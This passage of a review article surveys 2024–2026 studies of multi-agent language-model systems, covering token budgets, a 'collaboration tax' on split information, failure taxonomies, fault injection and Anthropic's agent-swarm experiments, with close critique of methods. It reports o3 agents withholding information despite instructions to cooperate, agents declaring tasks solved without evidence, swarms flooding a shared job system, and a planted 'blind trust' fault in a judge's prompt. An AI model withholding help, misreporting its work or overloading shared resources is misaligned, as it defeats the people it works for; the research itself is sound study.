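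With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 per cent, the debaters 38.0 and the sequential team 37.6. The single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with the best at every budget above 100 tokens. At 100 tokens, the debaters reached 37.0 per cent and the single agent 29.0, but that budget is too small for any of these systems to reason usefully.

A single agent and a team given the same token limit may use different amounts. With a nominal limit of 500 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0 per cent on one set of questions as a single agent and 66.0 per cent as a sequential team. Tran and Kiela found that a single Gemini agent's visible reasoning stopped well short of the limit, while a team, which calls the model several times, produced more visible reasoning. When they asked the single agent to list and weigh possible readings of the question before answering,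 Gemini's scores mostly rose under the same nominal limit.

Kim and colleagues state that every design in the scaling study had the same budget, 4,800 tokens per run on average, but they also report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. Their other figures also point to unequal use. Averaged across tasks, peers succeeded about as often as single agents but had only about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so they must have used roughly three times as many tokens. Extra tokens normally help, so the study, if anything, understates the teams' losses on PlanCraft. The 81 per cent gain on the finance tasks is less certain, because a single agent with three times the tokens might have narrowed the gap.

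### Information split among many agents

In the experiments so far, a single agent could in principle do the whole task. In other cases it can't, because the data are too large for one context window or belong to organisations that will not share them. Several agents then have to combine what they know by sending messages.

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave between 2 and 100 agents separate slices of the data for 30 computing problems. Ten of the problems are easy to divide. To find the largest number, for instance, each agent finds the largest in its slice and one agent compares the results. Another ten, such as running totals, mainly require each agent to exchange information with its neighbours. In the hardest ten, such as sorting a list, any slice can affect any part of the answer. The agents communicated through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files, and each had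 to submit the complete answer.

Averaged over all problems and team sizes, 36.9 per cent of agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 submitted the right answer, compared with 16.9 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2 per cent for Qwen3-Next-80B. DeepSeek's success rate was 62 per cent on the easy problems and 12 per cent on the hardest. No team of 50 or more agents solved any of the hardest problems.

Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to one agent, to separate the difficulty of the problems from the difficulty of working together. They define the loss as the percentage by which the team's success rate falls below the single agent's. If one agent solves 80 per cent of problems and a pair solves 60 per cent, the loss is 25 per cent. With GPT-OSS-120B, the loss was 15 to 49 per cent when the data was split between two agents. With 50 agents, the loss on the two harder types of problem was 80 to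 100 per cent.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents gather enough information but cannot combine it. They cite the many wrong answers that were nearly right. On the easy problems, 88 per cent of DeepSeek's answers fell within a set tolerance, while only 62 per cent were exactly correct. This is suggestive, but an answer can also be nearly right because one agent's slice of the data never arrived. The amount of data also grew with team size, so the largest teams had longer answers to write as well as more messages to manage.

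### The collaboration tax

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, studied pairs, which makes it easier to see where the information gets lost. They wrote 32 kinds of puzzle that a single agent should be able to solve, then divided each puzzle's information into two parts, neither of which is enough to find the answer. The method builds on a divided maze that Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) used in *The Collaboration Gap*. For a model *M* and a task *T*, the tax is

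tax(*M*, *T*) = *s*_solo(*M*, *T*) − *s*_pair(*M*, *T*)

Here *s*_solo is the average score of one agent that sees the whole puzzle, and *s*_pair is the average score of two copies of the same model that each see one part and exchange messages. Scores run from 0 to 1, with credit for partly correct answers, and each average covers 50 runs.

In a third condition, a single agent received both of the incomplete parts given to the pair and had to merge them itself. The table shows the averages for eleven models from seven providers.

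| Type of puzzle | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both parts | Two agents, one part each | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 0.322 |
| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 0.200 |
| Constraints, such as timetables | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 0.129 |

In one of the spatial puzzles, each agent has a map of a maze with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps show everything. A single agent's score fell by 0.049, from 0.748 to 0.699, when it had to merge two such maps. The score fell by another 0.273, to 0.426, when two agents had to merge the maps by conversation. So about 85 per cent of the total drop came from the conversation, and the models were mostly able to do the reasoning.

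The budgets here were also unequal, but they favoured the pairs. A pair could exchange messages for up to 50 rounds, while the single agent gave one answer and could revise it once.

Sun and colleagues identify four stages at which these conversations break down. The first is grounding, which requires every claim to come from something one of the agents can see. In a street-map puzzle, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent swapped rows and columns when it listed the walls on its map. Its partner corrected other coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the two agreed on a route based on the wrong wall positions. The next stage is querying, or asking the partner for a specific missing fact. Two GPT-4o-mini agents with a logic puzzle took turns announcing their clues but never asked each other for one, and they got 1 of 12 entries right.

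Integration means writing down the facts from both sides before proposing an answer. Two DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents skipped this stage in a maze and stopped after agreeing on a single move. The last stage is re-derivation, where the partner works through the proposed answer again before accepting it. In another maze, a DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent drew a combined map with a wall on one square, proposed a route through that square in the same message, and ended the conversation before its partner could check the route against the map.

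A language model labelled which stages were present in each run. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with the majority view of four human experts on a sample of 100. Two thirds of failed runs lacked at least two stages, but 13 per cent lacked none, so missing stages do not explain every failure.

To test whether the missing stages cause the failures, Sun and colleagues added four instructions to the agents' prompts: give the source of every figure, ask the partner a specific question early, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute the answer before finishing. The instructions removed about 38 per cent of the tax (plus or minus 14 percentage points) without retraining. On spatial puzzles, almost all of the benefit disappeared when the researchers dropped the instruction to recompute. On relational puzzles, the instruction to give sources mattered most.

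Some of this improvement may come from extra computation, because the agents wrote about 43 per cent more text with the new instructions, though they took fewer turns (15.9 instead of 18.2). The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The 38 per cent corresponds to a rise of 0.079 in the pairs' score, but an appendix that compares 31 of the tasks gives a rise of only 0.037.

The tax was smaller for more capable models. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score, while on constraint puzzles pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents did better than one agent alone. When the two agents ran on different models, the stronger one bore the loss. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.869 across the puzzles, and two copies of the weaker GPT-4.1-nano averaged 0.352. A mixed pair scored 0.73, well above the midpoint of 0.61 but below the score for two copies of Sonnet.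 GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed the same pattern when paired with GPT-4.1-nano. Sun and colleagues also divide the joint score using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff, but with two agents it deducts the same amount from each, so it can't show which agent bears more of the loss.

In the scaling study, too, how much a weak member hurt performance depended on its role. Kim and colleagues found that, on web research, strong subagents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak subagents under a strong one, for all three companies' models.

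The puzzles are artificial, and the researchers chose to divide them. The drop in performance therefore measures the effect of having to split information, and a developer can avoid it when everything fits in one context window. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models also did worse together than one alone at programming.

### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies a case in which an agent gains nothing by helping another, unlike agents working together on one puzzle. Ten copies of one model play 20 rounds of a game with 100 pieces of information. Each agent starts with its own share of the pieces and always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds which piece. Requests and replies are free, and an agent that sends a piece also keeps it.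 An agent earns money only from its own tasks, but the instructions tell all ten to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

The best strategy is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task once it is complete. An agent can request its pieces in one round and submit the tasks in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in 20 rounds. A program that followed this strategy averaged 204, and the percentages below are relative to that average.

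Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the communication at a time. When the software answers every request, the agents only have to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, so a low score suggests incompetence. When the software makes every request, the agents mainly have to decide whether to send what others need, so a low score suggests withholding.

| Model | Normal play | Software makes requests | Software answers requests | Share of requests answered in normal play |
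|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 108% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 88% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | 66% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 77% |

The last column can exceed 100 per cent because agents also sent pieces that nobody had asked for.

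OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of withholding. Its agents reached 95 per cent of the best result when the software answered requests for them, so they were able to play the game. When the software made their requests for them instead, they stayed at 15 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent pieces readily but was bad at asking for them and at submitting. The agents wrote private notes before acting, and 39 per cent of o3's mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage. One described a piece as "a great bargaining chip", although the game has no bargaining. The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned neither. Such notes don't necessarily show what caused an action, but here they fit the agents' behaviour.

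The diagnosis is much less convincing for o3-mini. Its agents answered 95 per cent of requests in normal play, so they hardly seem to have been withholding. When the software made the requests for them, their score fell from 50 to 17 per cent, although automating part of the work should have made the game easier. The large number of automatic requests may have changed how the agents behaved, or they may have replied more readily when they were also making requests themselves. In either case, the automated condition did not measure only their normal willingness to help.

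Three small changes raised most of the scores. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, took o3 from 34 completed tasks to about 100. Spelling out the best strategy in the instructions doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Yadav and colleagues suggest that incentives help agents that withhold pieces, while explicit instructions help agents that lack competence. GPT-5-mini only partly fits this pattern, because their own test showed that its problem was withholding, but it gained more from the instructions than from the bonus. Hiding the other agents' earnings helped several models but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15 per cent.

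The experiment has no single-agent baseline, so it measures how far a group falls short of its potential but not whether a group does better than one agent. It is also only weak evidence that ability and cooperation are unrelated. The correlation between a model's general ability and its result was 0.16, but with eight models even a correlation of 0.6 would not have been statistically significant. Sun and colleagues found that stronger models did clearly better when two agents had to find a shared answer. The two findings are compatible if ability helps agents communicate but does not by itself make them follow an instruction to help others.

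### Larger teams

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, November 2026) varied the number of agents from 1 to 32. Its title refers to Frederick Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, which warns that adding programmers can slow a software project down. The agents ran on a Kimi K2 model from the Chinese company Moonshot and built eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. As the number of agents grew, tokens per agent fell and then rose, with the lowest point at around eight agents for most of the applications.

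Wu and colleagues describe the region around eight agents as efficient, but tokens per agent are a poor measure of efficiency. If one agent builds a shop with 20,000 tokens and a team of eight uses 80,000, the team uses half as many tokens per agent but four times as many in total. In the experiment, total token use kept rising as the team grew. The researchers did not report the quality of the applications at each team size, so the results don't show whether the extra agents produced anything worth the additional tokens.

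A second experiment in the paper illustrates the problem of unequal budgets. Wu and colleagues designed a team in which specialists communicate mainly through a coordinator. On five applications, the team completed 84 per cent of the required functions, compared with 51 per cent for MetaGPT, an older system with several specialised agents, but it used four times as many tokens. Its lead was much smaller against Claude Code, which they treat as a single-agent system. The team completed 85.7 per cent of the functions and Claude Code 82.0 per cent, with about the same number of tokens, though the team took a third longer. With only five applications, a lead of that size may be chance.

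Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents on two Gemini models. Teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while those using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer. Extrapolating from how the number of turns grew with team size, the researchers estimate that six agents would take about 69 turns and ten would take 157, compared with 7 for a single agent. They conclude that a fixed budget leaves each agent too little room to reason once a team has more than three or four members, but this is hard to reconcile with Gemini 2.0 Flash doing best with seven.

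### Which models the tests cover

The newest models in these experiments include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and none of the named models is among the strongest available in December 2026. Kim and colleagues did test their statistical model on frontier models they hadn't used to fit it. On web research, its predictions of the teams' success rates were off by about 6 percentage points on average. This is some evidence that the pattern holds for other models, but only for one kind of task.

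As models improve and single agents solve more of a given set of tasks, the 45 per cent threshold implies that teams will have less to add, until developers move on to harder tasks. But the collaboration tax fell as models improved, so teams whose members have to hold separate information should lose less of it in conversation. These trends may not extend to withholding, where o3 did worse than the weaker o3-mini.

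## What execution records show about failure

The controlled tests measure how much a team gains or loses, but their scores do not show where a run went wrong. To find that out, researchers read the traces of individual runs, which show the mistakes agents make unprompted. Some also plant a fault in a running system to see what a given mistake leads to.

### Sorting failures by hand

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures found in about 150 traces from five open-source frameworks, which are ready-made programs for running a group of agents. One of them, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each of the six experts who read them spent over 20 hours doing so. The experts described the problems they saw without starting from a list of expected failures,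 compared their descriptions across frameworks, and stopped when further traces revealed nothing new.

Three annotators then tested the definitions. In each of three rounds, they independently labelled the same five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. To measure agreement, Cemri and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

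Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters because most types of failure are rare. Two annotators who each mark a failure in 10 per cent of traces at random will agree 0.1² + 0.9² = 82 per cent of the time, mostly because neither marks a failure. If they instead agree 98 per cent of the time, kappa is 0.16/0.18, or about 0.89.

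The annotators' agreement averaged 0.88 in the final rounds and 0.79 on two frameworks they had not used when writing the definitions. These high scores show that people who had worked on the definitions together applied them in the same way, but they don't show that the marked failures caused the runs to fail.

Labelling more traces by hand would have taken too long, so Cemri and colleagues gave the definitions and some labelled examples to OpenAI's o1 model. The model agreed with the human labels 94 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. It missed 23 per cent of the failures that people had marked, and 17 per cent of the failures it reported were absent from the human labels. These error rates are rough because the human-labelled set contained only 21 traces. The researchers then used o1 to label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

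### The most common failures

The classification, called MAST, has 14 types of failure in three categories.

| Category | Share of labelled failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%), disregarding the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against the agent's own written reasoning (13.2%), drifting away from the task (7.4%), assuming something instead of asking (6.8%) |
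| Verification | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The shares of the 14 types add up to 100 per cent, so they are shares of labels, not of runs. They also depend on the mix of frameworks. ChatDev, MetaGPT and the mathematics system AG2 supplied 83 per cent of the traces, while three other frameworks supplied only 30 each. Of those three, AppWorld often stopped too early and OpenManus tended to repeat steps.

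In one failed run, a supervisor agent and a phone agent had to log in to a service that accepted usernames only in a certain format. The phone agent did not tell the supervisor about this format, and the supervisor did not ask. They kept trying to log in without resolving the format problem, and after several failed logins the task failed. Cemri and colleagues label this as withholding information, although the supervisor's failure to ask matches another of their failure types. Sun and colleagues saw the same lack of questions in the pairs they used to measure the collaboration tax.

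Verification failures can be harder to notice. ChatDev once wrote a chess program that passed review because the code compiled. No agent checked the program against the rules of chess, and it was unusable. Many of the checking agents in the traces made only superficial checks like this, even when their prompts asked for thorough ones.

Most of these failures can happen to an agent working alone, which can repeat a step, misjudge when it has finished or check its work badly. Only two of the 14 types, withholding information from another agent and ignoring another agent's input, clearly require a second agent, and together they make up less than 3 per cent of the labels. Working in a group may still have caused many of the others, for example if an agent repeated a step because it did not know that another had done it. But the dataset has no matching single-agent runs to show how often this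 happened.

The list may also fit some groups better than others. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), Cemri and colleagues studied systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. In groups whose agents each keep a private context, the 2026 paper finds no counterpart to MAST's failure of repeating steps, but it adds other failures, such as the group never discovering that one of its agents has a useful ability.

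### What the failure rates refer to

The seven frameworks failed on between 41 and 86.7 per cent of their tasks. Cemri and colleagues ran these open-source frameworks on benchmarks for programming, mathematics and general assistance, mainly with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They did not measure any system in production, although some readers have taken the figures as failure rates for working commercial systems. For instance, Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, calls the frameworks "the production frameworks". Companies often use much more restricted arrangements, such as the customer-service handoffs that Reid and colleagues found.

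The failure rates can't be used to rank the frameworks either, because the frameworks were not all tested on the same tasks. Without a single-agent baseline, a failure rate of 60 per cent may mean only that the tasks were hard.

In a follow-up with IBM, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied MAST to newer models on ITBench, a benchmark in which agents do work such as diagnosing faults in a company's computer systems. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 2.6 types of failure per trace, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B averaged 5.3. In GPT-OSS-120B's runs, one early mismatch between reasoning and action often led to further errors. Across 310 traces, incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure for all three models tested, according to a summary of the same work by IBM and UC Berkeley. Agents tended to declare a problem solved without evidence from the system they were repairing.

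### Repairs

Changing the suspected cause and running the system again tests a diagnosis better than reading more traces. Cemri and colleagues did this with ChatDev, keeping GPT-4o as the model. In some traces, the chief product officer agent had ended a conversation without the chief executive's agreement. Rewriting the roles to give the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4 per cent. Adding a step to check the finished program against the purpose of the task raised it by 15.6 per cent, the largest gain from any repair they tried.

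Since the model stayed the same, these gains suggest that part of the problem was how the group was organised. But the evidence is limited. The first set of ChatDev traces on this benchmark covers 30 runs. On 30 tasks, gains of 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points would mean only about three and five more working programs. Many tasks still failed after the repairs.

Cemri and colleagues expect communication failures to be harder to repair. They argue that agents have to work out what other agents need to know, and that a better message format won't give them this ability. The experiments on the collaboration tax suggest that a few added instructions can still help.

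### Finding the decisive step

To repair a system, a developer needs to know which agent made the decisive mistake, and when. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and marked the responsible agent and step in each log. They then tested whether language models could identify them. The highest accuracy was 53.5 per cent for the agent and 14.2 per cent for the step. A model can therefore be fairly good at recognising types of failure, as o1 was, without being able to identify the decisive mistake.

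Part of the difficulty is defining a decisive mistake. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) proposes the earliest step after which the run can no longer succeed. If *h*ₜ is the trace up to step *t*, and Ω is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, the failure step is

*t*\* = min{*t* : Ω(*h*ₜ + *c*) = 0 for every possible continuation *c*}

In the login example, the first failed login was not the failure step, because the supervisor could still have asked about the format. A trace records only what happened, so an annotator has to guess what else could have happened.

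Rerunning the system from different points in a failed run would give some evidence of which step caused the failure. Suppose researchers restart the run 20 times after step 5 and 20 times after step 6. If eight of the first set succeed and none of the second do, step 6 probably caused the failure. But even 20 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 14 per cent, so the restarts can't prove that recovery was impossible after step 6.

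Another approach is to look for broken rules. AgentRx, a tool presented in Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, turns an agent's tool descriptions and the policies it must follow into checks that software can run on every step. On 115 failed runs that people had annotated, it was 23.6 per cent better at locating the critical step than prompting a model to find it. The method suits mistakes that break a written rule, but it may miss a plausible but wrong assumption that breaks none.

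### Planting faults on purpose

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that some faults are too rare to wait for and others would be unsafe to allow in a working system. Engineers who test conventional software solve this problem with fault injection, in which they deliberately introduce a fault at a chosen point and observe the consequences. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied fault injection to groups of language models, comparing structures such as one-way chains and chains in which agents can reply.

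In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) extended it to 15 types of fault, which they introduced in three ways. They edited prompts, for example to give an agent two conflicting roles. They intercepted agents' outputs and rewrote them, for example to replace a correct fact with a plausible false one. They also sent unaltered messages repeatedly or to the wrong agent.

The researchers tested three systems: MetaGPT on programming, Camel on shopping in a simulated online store, and Table-Critic on questions about tables. Each ran once with GPT-5 and once with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. For each fault, the robustness score is the number of tasks solved with the fault divided by the number solved without it.

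In Table-Critic, one agent writes an answer with its reasoning, a judge checks it, and another agent corrects the answer if the judge finds an error. To create a fault called blind trust, Jia and colleagues changed the judge's prompt to tell it to trust the first agent unconditionally, and then planted errors in that agent's reasoning. The system could recover only if the judge disregarded that instruction.

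With GPT-5, Table-Critic solved about 348 of 400 questions without the fault, but only about 22 of those with the fault. With DeepSeek-V3, the number fell from about 313 to 221. The table gives robustness scores as percentages for this and other faults.

| Planted fault | System | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information | MetaGPT | 45.3 | 23.3 |
| A plan that cannot be carried out | MetaGPT | 55.9 | 43.8 |
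| Conflicting roles | Table-Critic | 79.3 | 91.1 |
| Blind trust | Table-Critic | 6.3 | 70.6 |

GPT-5 recovered better than DeepSeek-V3 from false information and unworkable plans, which an agent can detect by comparing them with the original task. But its performance collapsed under blind trust, where the judge was instructed to accept the reasoning it was given. Jia and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5's greater obedience. Its judge generally accepted the faulty reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3's judge often questioned it.

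This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of obedience, because the two models differ in many other ways. The bad instruction was also in the judge's own prompt, where developers normally put their instructions, and the other agent contributed only the wrong reasoning. The result therefore shows that an obedient agent can miss another agent's mistakes when its prompt forbids checking, but not that GPT-5 would obey a bad instruction in another agent's message. Disobedience is not a good safeguard either, since an agent that ignores a bad prompt may also ignore a good one. Jia and colleagues recommend that agents stop and report a contradiction before taking an irreversible action.

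They also found large differences between systems. When they planted unworkable plans, MetaGPT's score fell as low as 43.8 per cent, but Table-Critic's stayed above 89 per cent. They say Table-Critic did better because it checks and corrects work in a loop, while MetaGPT passes work down a line, with each agent building on the previous one's output. The loop is a likely reason, but the two systems also perform different tasks. Running Table-Critic with its loop switched off would test this more directly.

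Ordinary software gave MetaGPT some protection by filtering out duplicate and misdirected messages before an agent read them. Its score stayed above 93 per cent when the researchers planted such faults.

Each task ran only once per condition, so the scores include some random variation. If a system solves a task half the time, repeating a successful run will fail half the time even without a fault. This matters most for Camel, which solved only 38 per cent of its tasks with GPT-5 under normal conditions. Blind trust reduced Table-Critic's score with GPT-5 by far too much for chance to explain.

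### The limits of traces

Fault injection partly shows what would have happened otherwise, which a trace alone does not. The tool described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) stores matching traces of normal runs and runs with a planted fault, although developers still have to compare them by hand. Planting a fault does not show how often it arises by itself, so researchers also need traces of undisturbed runs, both successful and failed.

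Many studies leave out successful runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, classifies only runs with a wrong final answer. This can make a behaviour look like an important cause of failure even if it is equally common in successful runs. Agents might repeat steps in 60 per cent of failed runs, for instance, but also in 60 per cent of successful ones. In their work with IBM, Cemri and colleagues therefore separate fatal failures, such as not knowing when to stop, from untidy behaviour that also occurs in successful runs.

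The reasoning an agent writes in its trace needs similar caution. It often looks like an explanation of the next action, but the agent may have acted for some other reason. In MAST, 13.2 per cent of the labels are for actions that contradict the agent's reasoning. Even when the two match, the reasoning may not have influenced the action. Researchers can test this by editing the reasoning and checking whether the action changes. Traces can also be falsified, as happened in a real incident covered in a later section.

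## Experiments in which agents meet as peers

Most of the failure records above come from groups whose agents had assigned roles. Among peers, who does what and whose claim counts depend on how the agents treat one another. Anthropic studied this in experiments for *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026). Nearly all of them used copies of a single Claude model in an artificial setting, and the company was testing its own products. Outside researchers have studied some of the same questions in similar experiments with other companies' models, and the conclusions on those questions are better supported.

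### Searching for software flaws

The 45 agents in the swarm mentioned in the first section all had the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and review one another's findings on their shared forum. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, the researchers assigned independent agents a section of code each to search. All the agents in the table ran on Claude Mythos Preview.

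| | Swarm with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 102,000 | about 310,000 |
| Tokens per flaw, core code only | about 203,000 | about 310,000 |

About half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core directories, where the independent agents had not been told to look. Counting only flaws in core code removes most of the swarm's apparent threefold advantage in efficiency, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on that basis. The swarm may still be somewhat more efficient, because the last row includes all its tokens, even those it spent outside the core. But the independent agents found only 21 flaws, and a second run of them could plausibly have found 15 or 30.

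The independent agents found 21 flaws, 12 of which were among the swarm's 266, so they added only nine. Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary because they had only 12 flaws in common, but that is more than half of what the independent agents found.

The experiment also doesn't show that the agents did better because they talked to one another. The swarm's agents built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and searched where they expected to find the most flaws. A group of 45 agents with the same freedom but no forum might have done as well. The choice of model clearly mattered, since a swarm running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

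### Building a game together

Searching for flaws is an easy task to share, because an agent that misses one does not spoil the others' work. Anthropic therefore also asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game for web browsers in 12 hours. Some swarms were told only in general terms to form teams, some were given a list of teams to form, and some had a chief executive agent whose assignments the rest had to follow. These differences hardly mattered, and every game was bad. The games ran at a speed unsuited to people, and their screens were almost incomprehensible.

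The models did differ in how they worked together. Programmers on a shared project submit each change as a pull request, which becomes part of the project once someone merges it. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 swarm opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 swarm opened 980, but both swarms merged only a small fraction. Many changes conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them.

The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely by staying out of one another's files. Anthropic measures this with a code-sharing score. If an agent wrote a share *p* of the code in a file, the other agents wrote 1 − *p*, and the score averages 1 − *p* over all files, with *p* as the weight:

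sharing = Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / Σ *p*

An agent that wrote all of one file and a fifth of another scores (1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8)/1.2 ≈ 0.13. Only Sonnet 5 had both a relatively high score and a high share of merged changes. Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws but kept to its own files just as Opus 4.8 did, so a model can evidently be better at the work without being better at sharing it.

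Neither measure is a strong indicator of success, though. Human programmers often divide a project by file to avoid conflicts, so a low sharing score can reflect a sensible plan. Sonnet 5's teamwork was better, but all the games were poor.

### Many agents, one choice

In an early run of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic also asked a swarm to build something impressive, and over half of the agents chose either a ray tracer, which computes realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

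Copies of one model that have just started have nearly identical histories, so they tend to act alike. When they share a resource, this similarity can do more harm than the correlated errors that weaken a vote. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system of limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that each asked for a place up to 30 times a second, or 108,000 times an hour. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

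Anthropic attributes the flood to the agents' similarity, but incentives could also explain it. An agent improves its own chances by asking more often, whichever model it runs on, and people do much the same when tickets for a popular concert go on sale. Running the test with a mixture of models would help separate the two explanations. Anthropic proposes a forum where agents could agree on rules, but its own results suggest this may not work. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, the agents all switched to betrayal at the same time even though they could communicate.

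### How a convention forms

Agents can also become alike by interacting. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) uses a naming game to show how. In each turn, the software picks two of 24 agents at random, and each agent chooses one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent sees the results of its own last five turns, and its prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a population.

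At first most pairs fail to match. But an agent that has just succeeded nearly always repeats its letter, and one that has just failed usually switches to its partner's, so any letter with a small lead spreads. Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents settled on a single letter by round 15, while Llama 2 populations took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

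Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even when single agents had no preference between them. In a version with only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time on their first turn, statistically indistinguishable from half. The bias appeared by the third turn. Agents that had played M and then Q, failing both times, went back to M in 85 per cent of cases, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45 per cent. Agents with mixed histories therefore leaned towards M, which made M more likely to succeed in later turns.

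Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, followed this up with more sensitive words. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate populations. For the pair "straight" and "gay", single Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger populations were also more predictable. As GPT-4o groups grew, their chance of settling on "African" over "White" rose from 63 to 100 per cent. Testing a single agent can therefore lead to a wrong prediction about which word a group will choose.

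Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how many committed agents it takes to overturn an established convention. They filled every agent's memory with one letter and added committed agents that always played the other. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 per cent with Llama 2, depending on the model and on which letter the population already used. Similar experiments with people found a threshold of about 25 per cent.

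The lowest figure may overstate the risk from infiltrators, because it applies to a population using the letter that the model tends to drift away from. In the same position, Llama 3.1 populations switched without any committed agents. The agents also earned points for matching whoever they met, and it made no difference which letter they matched on. A group with reasons for its convention could be harder to change.

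In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that the conventions are spontaneous. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked whether the setup was familiar. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move, and many predicted that play would settle on one option. The agents may therefore be reproducing published research from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that the simulation's code makes agreement close to automatic, because one rule narrows an agent's options to the last word that matched.

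In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models they asked assumed the game had two players. If every agent stuck to its first successful letter, as the models recommend, different pairs would stick to different letters and the population would never agree. They add that recognising the game can't explain why M beats Q, or why a population that has settled on one letter switches to another. The reply is convincing on these last two points. The agreement itself is a weaker finding, because very simple programs that follow the naming game's rules also reach it.

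### Sellers that should compete

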